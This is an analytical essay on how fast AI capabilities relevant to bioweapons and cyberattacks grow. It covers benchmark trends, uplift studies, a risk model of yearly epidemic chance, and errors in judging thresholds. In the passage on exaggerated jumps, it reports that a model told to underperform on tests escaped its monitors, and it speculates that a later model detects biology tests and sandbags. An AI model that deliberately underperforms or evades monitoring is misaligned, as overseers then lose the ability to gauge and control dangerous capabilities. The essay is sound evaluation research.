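The Virology Capabilities Test is easier to interpret because the best models still score in the middle of its range. SecureBio's chart of models released since late 2023 shows scores rising over time. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in the spring of 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% in September 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% that November.

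In logits, scores rose by 0.56 from o3 to Astra over about 16 months, or 0.4 a year, and by 0.13 from Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra over two and a half months, or 0.6 a year. The apparent speed-up comes from a difference of three percentage points, about the same as the spread among the four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested (about 59% to 62%), so progress in this series looks steady. Astra scored almost the same (57.7%) on a newer version of SecureBio's test that is harder to answer through shortcuts, so shortcuts probably don't explain much of the rise.

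Scores on other question sets have levelled off or fallen. A pre-release model that SecureBio tested in April 2026 beat every expert score on them. GPT-5.6 Sol then set new highs on three benchmarks, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Astra, a newer model, scored slightly lower than Sol on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and six points lower on World-Class Biology, which covers highly specialised knowledge. Astra probably doesn't know less biology overall. Developers train each model for many purposes, and a small loss in one subject can accompany gains elsewhere.

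### Biology results in the late-2026 system cards

The table compares the two models on the biology tests for which OpenAI's card reports scores for both. Where OpenAI tested two versions of Astra, the table shows the higher score. The last column gives the level that OpenAI treats as a sign that a model may have reached Critical, its higher capability threshold.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Indicative level |
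|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 66.5% | 65.9% | None given |
| World-Class Biology | 67.6% | 61.6% | None given |
| Rebuilding published biological AI models (share of published performance) | 69% | 83% | None given |
| Predicting how mutations change a protein's function (R²) | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Predicting results of an unpublished virus–host experiment (composite score) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
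| Designing DNA that certain proteins bind (wins against an existing tool) | 13.7% | 11.3% | 90% |
| Picking out proteins that bind a target | 7.6% | 0.0% | 30% |

The clearest gains are in rebuilding AI models and predicting protein function. Rebuilding an AI model is largely programming, so that gain may come more from better software skills than from better knowledge of biology. On the protein test, Astra closed a third of the gap between Sol's score and OpenAI's indicative level, but results from two models are too few to predict when a later model might reach that level. OpenAI set the levels for this test and the virus–host test after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledges that setting them is difficult.

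The last two rows provide very little evidence about the pace of progress. The DNA design test has 550 tasks, so chance could easily produce a difference of 2.4 points. OpenAI is retiring this test because another AI model judges the designs, so a high score might only mean that a model has learned to copy the judge's mistakes.

OpenAI is also retiring the protein-binding test. Each task offers five candidates, of which exactly one binds, but the model isn't told how many do. Some unreleased versions of Astra inferred the number from a label that the evaluators had accidentally left in the test's software. With that information, a model can score about 20% by guessing, well above Sol's 7.6%. The leak could therefore have made a model appear much better at biology even if it had learned nothing about proteins.

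SecureBio also gave Astra a protein design task. Two versions of Astra were the first models SecureBio had tested to produce workable designs within the limits on time and computing power. A first success under such limits is weak evidence of a jump, even if it looks sudden, because a model only slightly faster than its predecessor can be the first to finish in time.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, continued the mixed pattern. Mowshowitz describes slightly lower results on OpenAI's tests for the High level in biology and a small net gain on those for the Critical level. OpenAI also introduced several exploratory tests with this model, so they have no earlier results for comparison. One of them, Bio-Probe, measures whether a model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, according to the system card, as quoted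 by Turner.

A test with 21 experiments can detect only large changes. If a model predicted 14 of the outcomes correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would be roughly 45% to 83%. A successor that predicted 17 correctly might be much better or no better. Models taking Bio-Probe give probabilities rather than yes-or-no answers, which provides somewhat more information per experiment, but the number of experiments still limits the precision of the result.

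The simulated laboratory test by Sequitur Research covers what would be several weeks of work, including recovering from experimental mistakes, so it is closer to end-to-end work than any question set. But it assumes a well-equipped, advanced facility, and OpenAI hasn't yet decided what result would be concerning. Later scores can be compared with this one, but the score can't yet show where a model stands relative to a dangerous level.

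OpenAI also asked two leading pandemic scientists to try to get new threat ideas from a version of the model without biological safeguards. They concluded that it "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation". This is useful evidence about one model, but OpenAI will have trouble comparing it with a later judgment from other experts.

Models still have plenty of room to improve on some newer tests of ordinary laboratory work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records from 20 real decision points in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next experiment. Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria, Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%, and the lowest of the five agents met 18.4%. Progress is easy to track from scores in this range, but with only 20 tasks, the intervals for the top two models are about 15 points wide. In November 2026,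 OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a larger test of 100 routine tasks in interpreting raw data, and Astra improved on Sol there too.

### How much models help novices at a computer

The scores above are for models working alone, but a threshold for uplift depends on what people can do with a model. Zhang and colleagues measured this in a study published in February 2026. They gave novices difficult biology tasks on a computer, some lasting up to 13 hours. Some participants could use several models from mid-2025, including o3, while the others had only the internet. Overall, the novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and their success rate rose from about 5% to over 17%.

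These two figures don't quite match, since 17 divided by 5 is 3.4. The 4.16 is probably a ratio of odds, because the confidence interval the team gives for it (2.63 to 6.87) is for an odds ratio. A 5% chance means odds of 0.053, and multiplying that by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or a chance of 18%.

The multiple looks large mainly because the control group did so badly. The same odds ratio would raise a success rate of 50% to 81%, a gain of 31 percentage points but only 1.6 times as many right answers. Starting from 5%, it gives 3.6 times as many right answers but a gain of only 13 points. These novices still got more than four-fifths of the answers wrong, so "four times as accurate" may make them sound more competent than they were.

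The results on individual tests vary widely:

| Test | Internet alone | With models | Gain in points | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 | 4.0 |
| ABC-Bench, DNA fragment task | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 | 4.7 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 | 0.9 |

The absolute scores are low partly because the questions are hard. Experts with the internet scored 22.2% on the virology test and 31.0% on the pathogen test, and the novices with models beat them on both. On a molecular biology test, the experts scored 32.5% and the novices with models scored 25.3%.

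Strict marking also lowers the scores. On the virology, pathogen and molecular biology tests, participants had to pick out every correct statement from a list of 4 to 10, and they got no mark for a question if they made a single mistake. If a question has five statements and errors are independent, someone who judges each statement correctly 55% of the time will get 5% of questions right, and someone who does so 77% of the time will get 27% right. These are almost exactly the two groups' virology scores. A moderate improvement in judging each statement could therefore produce the fivefold difference.

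Models helped participants on seven of the eight benchmarks, but not on Long-Form Virology. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because every participant received the key scientific paper and didn't need help finding it. This result is less reliable than the others because the team accidentally left out part of the participants' instructions and some models refused to answer.

The sample was small. Ten people from non-scientific fields took the written tests, alternating between working with and without AI models, and 47 people with technical backgrounds did the coding tasks, usually one each. The effect is too large and consistent to be due to chance, but its size could differ considerably in another group.

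The study tested people only once, so it can't show a trend by itself. Two earlier studies had found little effect. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), describes OpenAI's 100-person study of GPT-4 as showing at most a mild, non-significant benefit. A RAND exercise likewise found no significant difference between attack plans made with and without a language model. The three studies used different tasks and scoring, so the apparent jump in uplift on computer-based work between GPT-4 and the models of 2025 may not be real. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing such estimates directly. They also conclude that the benefit so far is mainly in digital work, which fits the lack of a significant effect in the Active Site laboratory trial.

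Zhang and colleagues also found that the models often did better alone than with a novice. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices who used them. People could close part of this gap by learning to use the models better or relying on them more, so uplift might rise quickly even without a new model.

### Cyber operations

Cyber tests can show more of the path to a finished attack, because an agent can work through many linked steps on a practice network while a computer records how far it gets. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) tested models on AISI's 32-step simulated corporate network. With the same limit of 10 million tokens, the average number of completed steps rose with each new model generation, from 1.7 for GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

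This looks like steady progress because the researchers counted steps. If they had counted only completed attacks, every model would have scored zero, since even the best run stopped at 22 steps, and the first model to finish would have looked like a sudden jump. The step count is an uneven scale, but it shows progress well before any model completes the attack.

Anterola and colleagues call the range the best public measure of the multi-step ability that cyber thresholds describe, but they note that every run starts from the same point of access. The result therefore doesn't show how often a model could get into a network in a real attack.

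Astra's results look much more abrupt. In one of OpenAI's own tests, models try to break into 22 pieces of software similar to those in its internal systems. Sol succeeded on one (4.5%) and Astra on ten (45.5%). In another test, models must work out what 262 programs do without seeing their source code. Given four attempts at each, Sol solved 68.7% and Astra 99.2%.

The first result, in which Astra succeeded on ten of 22, is well above what a rough calculation from earlier progress predicts. AISI found that the cyber time horizon was doubling every 4.7 months, or about 0.4 doublings in eight weeks. If each doubling adds 0.6 logits, as on METR's software tasks, Sol's 4.5% success rate should have risen to about 6%, or one success in 22. Even if success on this test were five times as sensitive to ability, the forecast would be only about three successes.

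So wide a difference is unlikely to be due to luck alone, but luck could have affected its size. A model with a true success rate of 15% would succeed on one or none of 22 targets about one time in seven, so Sol may have been better than its score suggests. The eight weeks are the time between two publications, and OpenAI was already using Astra internally before its release. The result is among the best evidence of a jump in a hazardous skill between releases, though it comes from one developer and one pair of models.

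The second result is large too, but Astra missed only about two of the 262 programs, so a much stronger model could hardly score higher. OpenAI has retired two older tests for the High level in cybersecurity because the best models do too well on them.

Another test, on known flaws in a browser component, has the same problem. Astra scored 100% even on its lowest reasoning setting. OpenAI thinks exposure to older flaws during training may have inflated this score, since in one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used one it had memorized. OpenAI then built a version of the test using only flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than Sol, so memorization can't explain the whole difference.

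Ratings changed just as quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated Sol High in cybersecurity in July, and Astra became the first OpenAI model to reach Critical in September. A year before Sol, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) had reported that none of 18 models crossed even its early-warning line for cyber offence. The two organisations use different lines and different tests, and Shanghai AI Lab's sample left out o3, one of the strongest models of the time, so these results don't by themselves show a leap from no warning to the highest level in 14 months.

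Moonshot, a Chinese developer, reported another large rise in October 2026. Its previous model scored 33% on a hacking test, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, 2026). Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 90.5% before Moonshot removed cyberattack material from its training, and 81% afterwards.

The removal lowered the model's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the gain over the previous model. On the logit scale, the drop was 0.8 out of a gain of 3.0, or more than a quarter. The removal also doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. A change in training data can therefore substantially raise or lower a model's hacking score, which is one reason a trend from earlier models may not predict the next one. But the released model still scored far higher than its predecessor, so most of the gain must have come from something else,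 such as better general programming skill.

### What can exaggerate a jump

Time between releases can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a developer's models score 27% on a test and improve by a constant 0.25 logits a month. The next model will score 38% if it is released two months later, but 73% if it is released eight months later, which looks like a breakthrough. Kimi's rise from 33% to 81% could reflect either a fast pace or a long gap, since the two scores alone don't show how much work separates the models.

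Evaluators can also raise a score by giving a model more resources. Folkerts and colleagues found that increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens raised performance by up to 59%. Comparing GPT-4o's average of 1.7 steps with the best later run of 22 steps gives a 13-fold improvement, but comparing averages at an equal budget gives less than a sixfold improvement. Chan and colleagues point out that a better harness can have a similar effect.

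The number of attempts allowed can also make the same improvement look larger or smaller. If all 262 programs in OpenAI's test were equally hard and the four attempts were independent, Sol's 68.7% would mean a 25% chance of success on each attempt, and Astra's 99.2% would mean 70%. The gain on a single attempt would then be 45 points instead of about 30, but only 1.9 logits instead of 4.0, because allowing four attempts puts Astra's score so close to 100%. These figures are only illustrative, since real programs differ in difficulty.

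A better prompt can reveal knowledge that a model already had. In the LabBench test, agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. When Reilly and colleagues added a one-sentence hint, the models often showed in their answers that they had the necessary knowledge. Results could therefore improve suddenly, without any new knowledge of biology, if a user learns to supply such hints or a new model no longer needs them. Someone without training may not know which hint to give, so the size of this effect depends on the user.

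Changes in grading can also move scores. OpenAI found that the public grader for one cyber test often misjudged which flaw a model had exploited, which artificially capped scores. It built a better grader for Astra's card. It also slightly changed how it scores the test of browser flaws, which raised results overall. Comparing Astra's new scores with those in Sol's original card would mix these changes with real progress, so OpenAI should rerun the older model under the new rules whenever it can.

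Most of these effects exaggerate progress, but a model that deliberately underperforms would hide it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on tests, its monitors did not detect it. Mowshowitz worries that GPT-6.2 Astra may detect biology tests and underperform on them. OpenAI has reported more signs that this model can distinguish when it is being tested, but a slightly lower score is weak evidence of deliberate underperformance because ordinary variation between models can also produce one. If a model did underperform deliberately, measured progress would level off, then appear to jump as soon as evaluators found a way to elicit the model's full capability.

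## Why steady gains can bring a sudden change in risk

Some people who worry about advanced AI argue that models could go from harmless to dangerous within months, even if their general ability grows steadily. They argue that success at practical tasks, such as guiding a novice through a whole project, rises steeply with general ability, so a modest gain can take a model from usually failing to usually succeeding. They also expect the abilities needed for a catastrophe to arrive close together, because all of them depend on general ability and none is far beyond the best humans. If one arrives late, the others will have had extra time to improve. People usually make this argument about AI systems that act against humanity, but it also applies to misuse.

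### The chess example

Chess is a popular illustration. Players and programs have Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result of a game. If a program is rated d points above its opponent, its expected score is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400))

The Elo formula for chess ratings uses the same success curve, with about 174 points to one logit. *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a 2018 post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), reports that the best programs have gained about 50 points a year, or 0.29 logits. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes fairly regular progress from 1984 to 2018, apart from a jump in 2008 equal to about four years of normal gains.

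In the usual account, a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and to lose 90% ten years later. A gain of 50 rating points a year is somewhat too slow to produce that reversal. An expected score of 90% requires a lead of 382 points, so the program would have to gain 763 points, which would take about 15 years. After ten years, its expected score would be 66%. The 2008 jump may explain part of the difference.

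The change is quicker if the outcome that matters is a match instead of a single game, even if the program improves at the same pace. Suppose the program and an opponent play 25 games without draws, and whoever wins more games wins the match. When the program's chance of winning each game rises from 40% to 60%, its chance of winning the match rises from 15% to 85%. At 50 rating points a year, that takes less than three years.

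### A project with ten stages

Marking an answer wrong because of one bad token can exaggerate how suddenly a model improves. But all-or-nothing scoring is the right measure for a project that fails if any stage fails. Economists call such a project an O-ring process, after the part whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor on one consequence, that when automation makes some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

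Suppose a project has ten stages, and success at one doesn't affect the chance of success at another. The chance of succeeding at all ten is then the product of the ten separate chances. Suppose also that the chance of success rises at nine of the stages first, and at the tenth later.

| | Each of the nine stages | Tenth stage | Average across stages | End-to-end success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 80% | 5% | 72.5% | 0.7% |
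| The nine stages improve | 99% | 5% | 89.6% | 4.6% |
| The tenth stage improves | 99% | 50% | 94.1% | 46% |

The tenth stage is the bottleneck because end-to-end success can't exceed 5% while that stage stays at 5%, even if the other nine become perfect. An evaluator who averages the stages' success rates would see a 17-point gain followed by one of less than five points, but end-to-end success would rise by four points and then by 41.

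The two improvements are similar on the logit scale, with each of the nine stages gaining 3.2 logits and the tenth gaining 2.9. If the tenth stage improved first, end-to-end success would rise from 0.7% to 6.7% and then to 46%, so the larger rise in percentage points would still come second. This supports the claim that an ability's late arrival may not make the change any less sudden.

Even so, the final rise takes time. If the success rate on the tenth stage improves by 0.25 logits a month, it takes about a year to rise from 5% to 50%. After six months it is 19%, and end-to-end success is 17%. An evaluator who tests the whole project every three months would see the rise under way, but would miss it by testing only the nine easier stages.

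### What repeated attempts add

People can try again after they fail. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − q)^n. Over ten attempts at the whole project, the chances in the table's three rows rise to 6.5%, 37% and 99.8%. The first improvement, which looked minor for a single attempt, adds about 31 percentage points over ten.

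Retrying single stages helps even more. At the starting values, someone who can tell which stage failed and repeat it up to ten times has a 40% chance of finishing the project, because each of the nine easier stages is almost certain to succeed and the tenth has that same 40% chance. Help with diagnosing failures could therefore matter more than its effect on a first attempt suggests.

But attempts are rarely independent. A 5% chance might mean that one person in 20 can do the stage reliably and the others can't do it at all, in which case trying again doesn't help. Attempts also take time, and many people give up. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses past plots and a forecasting survey to estimate how long would-be attackers persist, and checks his estimates against data on diets, gym memberships and New Year's resolutions. Of those who put in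 one month of effort, he expects 32% to reach three months, 16% six months and 8% a year.

The survey asked 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records how likely a science graduate would be to succeed at the laboratory work without new AI help. The median answer was 0.8% after three months of effort, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Righetti combines these answers with the survey's forecasts of how long people would keep trying, and calculates that 63% of the expected successes would come from the few who continue for at least a year. To raise the overall success rate much, a model would therefore have to speed up novices a great deal in their first three to six months, before most of them quit.

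### How steep the curve is in practice

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of how model performance varies with task length, found a much flatter curve than the argument assumes. Experienced workers rated the output of 41 models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work. A response counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

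The team also showed how a chain of dependent steps could produce a success curve. Suppose that a task of length T contains N critical steps and that N grows with length:

log N = log N₀ + γ log T

Here N₀ is the number of critical steps in a task one unit long, and γ determines how quickly the chain grows as tasks get longer. On each attempt, the model can complete B critical steps before its first fatal mistake, and it succeeds if B is at least N. If log B varies around an average m with a logistic distribution of spread σ, the chance of success, P, follows this equation:

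ln(P/(1 − P)) = (m − log N₀)/σ − (γ/σ) log T

A better model has a higher m, which raises the logit of success by the same amount at every task length. Success falls steeply with length if longer tasks contain many more dependent steps, or if the model can complete about the same number of steps each time. It falls more gradually if tasks take longer for other reasons, such as having more independent parts.

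In the workers' ratings, a tenfold increase in task length lowered the logit of success by only 0.27, which would take a 60% success rate down to 53%. When Mertens and colleagues re-estimated the relation from METR's data, mostly on software, the drop was 1.08 logits, which would take 60% down to 34%. METR's curves for single models are steeper still, falling by 0.6 logits for each doubling of task length, or about 2.0 for a tenfold increase.

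Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. On tasks that take people 90 minutes, the best models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues call this pattern a rising tide, as opposed to a crashing wave, in which models suddenly become able to do tasks of a certain length.

This is strong evidence that the curve isn't steep for every kind of task, and the slope for scientific jobs was similarly flat, at 0.24. But each task came with all the information needed, and the models had to answer in no more than 700 words. They didn't have to use tools, recover from a failed experiment or deal with the effects of an early mistake over weeks of work. We can therefore learn a lot from the results about written advice on a single task, but much less about a long project.

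Gradual progress on individual tasks can rapidly raise the chance of completing a project that requires many of them. If a project required ten such tasks in a row, with independent chances of success, a rise from 60% to 70% on each task would raise the project's chance of success from 0.6% to 2.8%. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88% to 97% per task by 2030 if recent progress continues. At those rates, the ten-task project would succeed 28% to 74% of the time.

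Cyber operations provide a more direct test. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack on AISI's 32-step simulated corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. According to The Decoder, it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. An average gain of six steps therefore came with a rise in completed attacks from zero to 30%. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, points out that Mythos Preview was broadly on the existing trend for separate security challenges, and that completing the chain was the new result.

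The argument predicts this pattern, but part of the change may have been a real acceleration, because AISI's later analysis of time horizons put the model above the trend. The steps also seem to have differed in difficulty. If all 32 had been equally hard and independent, a model that averaged 16 steps would have finished about 22% of its runs, and one that averaged 22 would have finished about 46%. Both models finished a smaller share than that. With so few runs, this could be chance, but it would also happen if a few late steps were much harder than the rest.

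### Obstacles that models don't remove

A model can't raise a project's chance of success above the limit set by the stages it doesn't affect. If the project also depends on money, equipment and secrecy, and someone has only a 10% chance of managing all three, even perfect technical advice can't raise their chance of success above 10%. Organisations add further obstacles. For example, a Soviet production plant needed years of work alongside the original designers to reproduce their weapon.

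One expert who reviewed Righetti's work wrote that the cost of resources "puts some ceiling on the upper limit of increase". The reviewer added that the risk would rise substantially if equipment and materials became cheaper and easier to get. A model that had seemed relatively harmless could therefore become more dangerous without any improvement in AI.

Many of the experts Righetti interviewed doubted that any single obstacle blocks every attempt. They compared the obstacles to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. Removing one obstacle matters less when the others are strong, but removing several can multiply the risk.

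### When stages aren't independent

Multiplying the chances of success at separate stages can seriously underestimate the chance of completing them all, because someone who is good at one stage is often good at the next. Suppose that anyone who can do a harder stage can also do every easier one. The chance of completing all the stages then equals the chance of success at the hardest stage. In the ten-stage example, it would start at 5%, stay there while the other nine stages improved, and rise to 50% when the hardest stage improved. That last improvement would still multiply the chance of success by ten, but the starting chance would be about seven times as high as if the stages were independent.

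Righetti uses surgery to illustrate the problem. If a procedure has 14 hard steps and each has a 3% chance of error, treating the errors as independent gives a 65% chance of completing it without a mistake. But a surgeon who has completed the first ten steps is probably better than average, so their chance of completing the rest should be higher. He warned his reviewers about the "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people split an event into many stages and give each a modest chance without assuming that all the earlier stages have succeeded, and so underestimate the chance of the whole event.

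### Whether the abilities arrive together

If general ability drives every stage, all the stages should improve at about the same time. Recent results only partly support this, since hacking scores rose sharply between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra while most biology scores changed little. Models' ability to help with practical laboratory work could similarly lag years behind their written knowledge.

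A delay gives developers time to study the abilities that models gain first and build safeguards. It helps less if developers don't know which ability is missing. In the ten-stage example, someone who believed the nine stages covered the whole project would think it was nearly solved and be puzzled that nobody succeeded. They might conclude, shortly before the tenth stage improved, that models pose little risk. Researchers made a smaller mistake of this kind in the novice laboratory trial, when they first attributed most cloning failures to the steps after choosing materials.

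### Many users with different skills

An uplift threshold concerns a population of people, and because people vary, the number who can succeed can rise gradually even when each person's change from failure to success is abrupt. Suppose each potential user needs a model of a certain quality, always failing below it and always succeeding above it. If models become good enough for the most skilled users this year and for the least skilled ten years later, with the rest spread evenly between, about a tenth of the users will become able to succeed each year.

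In chess, a program that gains 50 rating points a year takes about 15 years to go from losing 90% of its games against one grandmaster to winning 90%. But programs took about half a century to cross the full range of human players. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* finds that programs had entered that range by 1957, and that the top program's rating didn't pass the top human's until 2006.

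The smoothing could be weaker for misuse. Potential attackers with little training far outnumber those with a lot, so each time models reduce the skill needed, they could bring in a larger group than before. Many users also rely on the same few models. If a model gives everyone the same bad advice about one stage, a new release that corrects it could help all of them at once.

### Righetti's model of yearly risk

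Righetti, a researcher at the non-profit GovAI, combines these considerations in a model of a single threat: an individual or a group of up to five, acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation, who starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. He calculates expected deaths a year by multiplying six parameters:

1. The number of people with a given level of training and enough money.
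2. The share who could make a known virus in a laboratory.
3. The share of those who would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory.
4. The share who would try in a given year.
5. The chance that an attack becomes an epidemic.
6. The number of deaths if it does.

His main scenario assumes two results from future tests. In a randomised trial, models raise the share of science graduates who can make a known virus within three months by ten percentage points. The models also help graduates write attack plans that a panel of security experts scores seven out of nine, or "satisfactory". The scenario leaves out new safeguards so that decision-makers can judge their value.

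The table shows the first four parameters. An arrow marks a change from the baseline to the scenario.

| Parameter | Biology PhDs with laboratory training | Science graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |

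Righetti labels the third row of his tables as the share who would be "caught or otherwise stopped", but his calculation uses it as the share who would not be.

At the baseline, 20 million science graduates × 1% × 26% gives 52,000 people who could succeed. If 0.03 per million of them try each year, that is 0.0016 attempts. Adding the other two groups brings the total to 0.008 attempts a year, or roughly one every 120 years. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of becoming an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.16%. The same calculation for the scenario gives 1.14%.

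His published figures are slightly different, at 0.15% and 1.05%, because he gave each parameter a range of possible values, usually with a long upper tail, rather than a single central value. A computer drew a value for each parameter at random, multiplied them, and repeated this 100,000 times. The published figures are the medians of the results, and the intervals contain the middle 90%.

| | Baseline | Scenario |
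|---|---|---|
| Righetti, yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02%–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15%–12.75%) |
| Reviewers, yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.1% (0.01%–1%) | 0.6% (0.1%–3.3%) |
| Righetti, expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,000–305,000) |

The baseline and scenario estimates depend on many of the same uncertain inputs, so the overlap between their intervals doesn't mean that the scenario might leave the risk unchanged. If far fewer people want to cause an epidemic than Righetti assumes, for example, both estimates fall. The model is therefore more informative about the relative increase in risk than about its absolute level.

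The reviewers were six subject experts and five forecasters with strong track records. Their median estimates amount to a sixfold rise, close to Righetti's sevenfold. But they had read a draft of his reasoning and estimates before giving their own, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent estimates would be. The median subject expert expected only a threefold rise, from 0.2% to 0.6%.

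### Which assumptions drive the result

The ten-point rise among science graduates accounts for only about a third of the increase. The table below starts from the baseline and applies the scenario's changes one after another, using the central values.

| Change | Yearly chance of an epidemic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.16% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Their willingness to try doubles | 0.82% |
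| Biology PhDs' laboratory success doubles | 0.94% |
| Others' laboratory success rises tenfold and their willingness doubles | 1.14% |

Because the parameters multiply, how much each change seems to contribute depends on the order in which the changes are made. Whatever the order, an uplift trial would directly measure only the rise in graduates' laboratory success. Righetti assumes that a model good enough to produce that rise would also help the other groups, and that more people would try if they thought they could succeed. These assumptions are plausible, but a trial with science graduates can't test them.

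Better attack planning doesn't raise any number in the table. Righetti reasons that the few graduates who could succeed without AI are unusually capable, so they would also be good at overcoming practical obstacles. The much larger group who succeed with AI would be less capable on average. He assumes that better planning roughly makes up for their lower ability, so he leaves the figure at 26%. Without it, that share would presumably fall and the risk would rise less.

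Willingness to attempt epidemic terrorism is among the hardest parameters to estimate. Righetti estimated it by comparison with other rare crimes. Known cases of people seeking unconventional weapons suggested about 0.01 attempts per million science graduates a year, while attempts to assassinate US presidents suggested about 0.1 per million people. His figure of 0.03 for graduates lies between the two. Public records may miss many plots, and publicity about one attack could inspire others.

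Raising both ability and willingness has a much larger effect than raising either alone. When Righetti raised only the science graduates' laboratory success rate, to 10%, the median stayed below 10,000 expected deaths a year, because "other bottlenecks limit the total effect". When Righetti raised only their willingness, to one per million, the median stayed below 33,000. Raising both took it above 100,000.

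In Righetti's model, if nothing else changes, each extra percentage point of laboratory success among science graduates adds about 0.03 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. A sudden rise in that chance would therefore have to come from a sudden rise in one of the parameters, or from several rising together.

Raising graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11% would take a gain of 2.5 logits. Scores on the Virology Capabilities Test have recently risen by roughly 0.5 logits a year. If laboratory success improved at that pace, which no trial has shown, the rise would take about five years. Success would reach 3.4% halfway through that period, then gain another 7.6 points by the end. With everything else fixed, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.16% to 0.24% in the first half and to 0.47% in the second. At five times the pace, the whole rise would take about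 a year.

The novice laboratory trial doesn't show whether models already provide this much help. Its wide confidence interval included a rise of about ten points, but a ten-point rise on its separate, simplified tasks wouldn't be equivalent to a ten-point rise in Righetti's model.

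## How a misread scale leads threshold judgements astray

Developers who use test scores to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold can get it wrong. Most of the common mistakes make the model look safer than it is, but one makes it look more dangerous.

### Drawing a straight line from low scores

Suppose last year's model scored 2% on a hard test and this year's scores 4%. Someone who extends the line by two points a year will expect scores to reach 50% in 23 years. On the success curve, the same change is a gain of 0.71 logits, and at that pace scores will reach 50% in only about four and a half years, so the straight line puts the danger much too far in the future.

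Experts have made errors of this size about biology. Participants in the survey behind Righetti's estimates expected language models to need until 2030 to gain certain risky abilities. Models gained some of them within months, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. OpenAI's o3, for example, matched a group of top virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The participants may not have extrapolated in a straight line, since they could also have misjudged how fast developers were working. But anyone who planned safeguards around their forecast would have been about five years late.

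A straight-line forecast is easier to defend than it looks, because low scores contain little information. On a test with 100 questions, scores of 2% and 4% are two and four right answers, a difference that chance could easily produce. The true rates could be 3% in both years, which would mean the models didn't improve, or 1% and 6%, which would put a score of 50% only a year and a half away. Predicting a steep climb on every new test would also raise many false alarms. The straight-line forecast does most harm when a developer treats it as a finding and postpones safeguards because of it, even though the data are consistent with almost any rate of progress.

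### A bar the test may be unable to register

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic ran a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, or 2.53 times the control group's score.

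Anthropic had concluded that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that significant additional risk would begin at a "total uplift" of five times or a "raw uplift" of 0.8. But if scores stop at 100%, no model could produce a fivefold uplift from a 25% baseline, because even perfect plans from every participant would be only a fourfold uplift. Ho and Berg noticed the problem, but pointed out that Anthropic hadn't given the range of possible scores.

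The other bar matters just as much, because reaching either would have been enough. Ho and Berg also found the meaning of "raw uplift" unclear. The table shows what three possible meanings would require when the control group scores 25%.

| Possible meaning of a raw uplift of 0.8 | Score needed with Claude | Possible if scores stop at 100%? |
|---|---|---|
| The group with Claude averages 80% | 80% | Yes |
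| It scores 80 percentage points more than the control group | 105% | No |
| Its gain over the control group is 80% of its own score | 125% | No |

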